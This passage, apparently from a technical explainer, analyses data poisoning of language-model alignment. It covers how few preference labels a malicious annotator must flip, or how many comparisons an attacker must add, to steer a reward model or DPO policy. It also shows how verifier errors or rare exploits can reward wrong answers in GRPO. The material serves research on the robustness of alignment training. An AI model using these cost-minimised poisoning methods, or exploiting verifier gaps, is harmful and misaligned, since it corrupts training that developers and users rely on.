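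Xu also trained a 72-billion-parameter model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly modifying the safety reward model greatly changed several benchmark scores, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. Xu doesn't give the size of the reward change, and he compares only one trained model per condition, although he notes elsewhere that training runs vary. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, at which a relative reward change of 0.005 can turn odds of 1:99 into even odds at the optimum. A policy that changes steeply but continuously with the reward could therefore produce the same result. Xu writes in an appendix that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation.

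### How many labels must change

Annotators change the reward only through their labels. Reward models are commonly trained using the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer y to answer z with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))), where r is the reward. If many people compare the same two answers and the reward model can give each answer any score, the fitted difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds in their labels. An even split gives a difference of 0, and an 80:20 split gives log 4 ≈ 1.39.

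Suppose 100 labels are evenly split between y and z, and the reference model makes z 99 times as likely as y. For the language model to make them equally likely at β = 0.1, y's reward must be 0.46 higher than z's, which requires about 61 labels in y's favour. An attacker must therefore flip about 11 labels. At β = 0.01, one or two are enough. If the reference model instead makes y and z equally likely but annotators prefer z by 80 to 20, the attacker must flip 30 labels at any β, because the two rewards must be equal.

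In practice, a reward model scores answers using shared features, so a label on one pair also affects the scores of other answers. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies a malicious annotator who can flip labels but can't edit prompts or answers. The reward is a weighted sum of n features, with weights fitted to N comparisons. Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the feature differences between the two answers in each comparison, and let θ be the vector of probabilities that the first answer is labeled as preferred. The fitted weights depend on θ only through Φθ. If an attack changes θ by v, any change ζ with Φζ = Φv produces the same reward. The attacker can find the ζ that requires the least label flipping, while keeping every probability between 0 and 1, by solving a convex program.

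For example, suppose length is the only feature. The answers differ by one unit of length in three comparisons and by three units in a fourth. All four labels favour the shorter answer. Flipping either the first three labels or only the fourth makes the fitted reward independent of length.

Kusaka and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Let w be the projection of v onto the row space of Φ, which is the part of v that affects the fit. The total change in label probabilities is then at least

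Σ wᵢ² / max |wᵢ|.

The lower bound holds because ζ has the same projection as v, so Σ wᵢζᵢ = Σ wᵢ². That sum can't exceed max |wᵢ| times the total absolute change Σ |ζᵢ|, so the total absolute change is at least Σ wᵢ² / max |wᵢ|. In the length example, w is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75) and the bound is 0.75/0.75 = 1, which matches the one flip required. The upper bound is the total absolute change in the original attack, or in a certain mixture of v and w if that is smaller.

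If training leaves the features fixed, adding more features never reduces the label change needed to reach a given target reward, because each feature adds a condition that ζ must satisfy. If training also changes the features, the guaranteed minimum change can be much smaller, though Kusaka and colleagues consider that bound conservative. The theory assumes that the attacker knows the features and can adjust label probabilities continuously, and that training finds the exact best fit.

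Their experiments on language models began with an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make answers longer. They then reduced the number of flips while trying to preserve the effect. "Length increase" is how much longer the average answer is than that of a model trained on the original labels.

| Data set and model | Flips after reduction | Length increase, original attack | Length increase, fewer flips |
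|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 4.3% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 4.5% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 4.6% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 3.5% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 3.5% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 4.0% | 163% | 127% |

The reduction in flips was larger on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, than on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907. There was no reduction on a third data set, which had fewer training comparisons than features. On HH-RLHF, the attack with fewer flips was also weaker, so part of the reduction came from weakening the attack. The experiments don't establish the minimum number of flips needed to lengthen answers, because the method keeps the original attack's reward as its target, and a different reward might lengthen answers with fewer flips.

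Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to preference labels without a reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in features up to a normalising term, flipping one label changes the training gradient by a vector that doesn't depend on the current policy. The effects of several flips therefore add up. Training can settle at the attacker's target policy only if the gradient there is zero, so the number of flips must be at least the length of the original gradient at the target divided by the length of the longest vector that a single flip can add.

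### Adding comparisons instead of flipping labels

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds new comparisons and leaves the existing ones alone. Rewards are linear in features, and the attacker can find a pair of answers with any desired feature difference. While fitting the reward, a term of strength λ pulls the weights towards zero. If there are no existing comparisons and the language model has a KL penalty, the attacker needs at most

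λ‖ω†‖² / 0.278

comparisons, rounded up, where ω† is a set of reward weights that makes the target policy optimal. The constant is the maximum of x/(1 + eˣ), which limits how much each comparison can do to offset the pull towards zero.

By the optimal-policy formula, the target policy π† is optimal when the reward is β log(π†/π_ref), so ω† is proportional to β and the bound is proportional to β². Making the penalty ten times weaker divides the bound by 100, before rounding.

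With N existing comparisons and one decision per prompt, the bound gains a term of 2N‖ω†‖/0.278. For N = 10,000 and ‖ω†‖ = 0.5, this term is about 36,000 added comparisons, or about 3,600 if β is ten times smaller. These numbers are high because the bound covers the worst case, in which the existing data conflict with the target policy as strongly as possible. Without a KL penalty, the target policy must outperform its neighbouring policies by a margin, and the bound depends on that margin and the number of state-action pairs.

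For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound of roughly λD²/0.278 − N, where N is the number of comparisons in the data set and D is the distance between the parameters of the target and reference policies, minus a tolerance. With λ = 1 and D = 10, the first term is about 360, so the bound is uninformative once N reaches about 360.

The paper concludes that DPO becomes harder to steer than RLHF as the target policy moves away from the reference policy. But part of the difference comes from applying the same λ to both methods. If both use the same features, the policy parameters must move 1/β times as far as the reward weights, so for β below 1 the same λ makes the DPO attack harder. The paper contains no experiments and leaves label flipping to future work.

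### When an automatic verifier is wrong

For programming and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic verifier that gives 1 to answers that pass and 0 to those that fail. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask how many mistakes such a verifier can make before training favours wrong answers. A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate. The gap between them is

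g = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

Training favours wrong answers over correct ones when the verifier's two error rates add up to more than 1. If the verifier rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, g is 0.5 and training still favours correct answers. If it rejects 60% of correct answers and accepts 50% of wrong ones, g is −0.1 and training favours wrong answers.

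Rad and colleagues analyse GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Without a KL penalty, p changes at the rate

−η g p²(1 − p)² / σ.

If g is positive, p falls towards zero even with a noisy verifier, but more slowly. With a perfect verifier, training ten times as long eventually makes p about 100 times smaller. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, the same increase in training makes p only about ten times smaller. A model that never produces a correct answer can't learn, because p stays at 1.

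The experiment trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code and added artificial errors to the verifier's results. As predicted, accuracy on separate validation problems rose when g was positive and fell when g was negative.

With a KL penalty, noise can also affect the final policy. If the model maximises expected reward under the penalty, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(g/β). Suppose the reference model's odds are 1:99 and β is 0.1. A perfect verifier raises them to about 222:1, but one with g = 0.5 raises them only to about 1.5:1. When g is between 0 and about 0.46, training still makes a correct answer more likely, but wrong answers remain more common.

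The threshold also assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier noise, cites work on naturally occurring false positives and on whether errors within a GRPO group are independent. Real verifiers may pass one kind of wrong answer more often than others. Suppose correct answers pass 90% of the time and most wrong answers 10%, but one rare exploit always passes. The average error rates are far below the threshold, yet the exploit earns 0.1 more on average than a correct answer. If the reference policy's odds of the exploit against a correct answer are 1:99, the optimal policy's odds are about 1:36 at β = 0.1 and 222:1 at β = 0.01.
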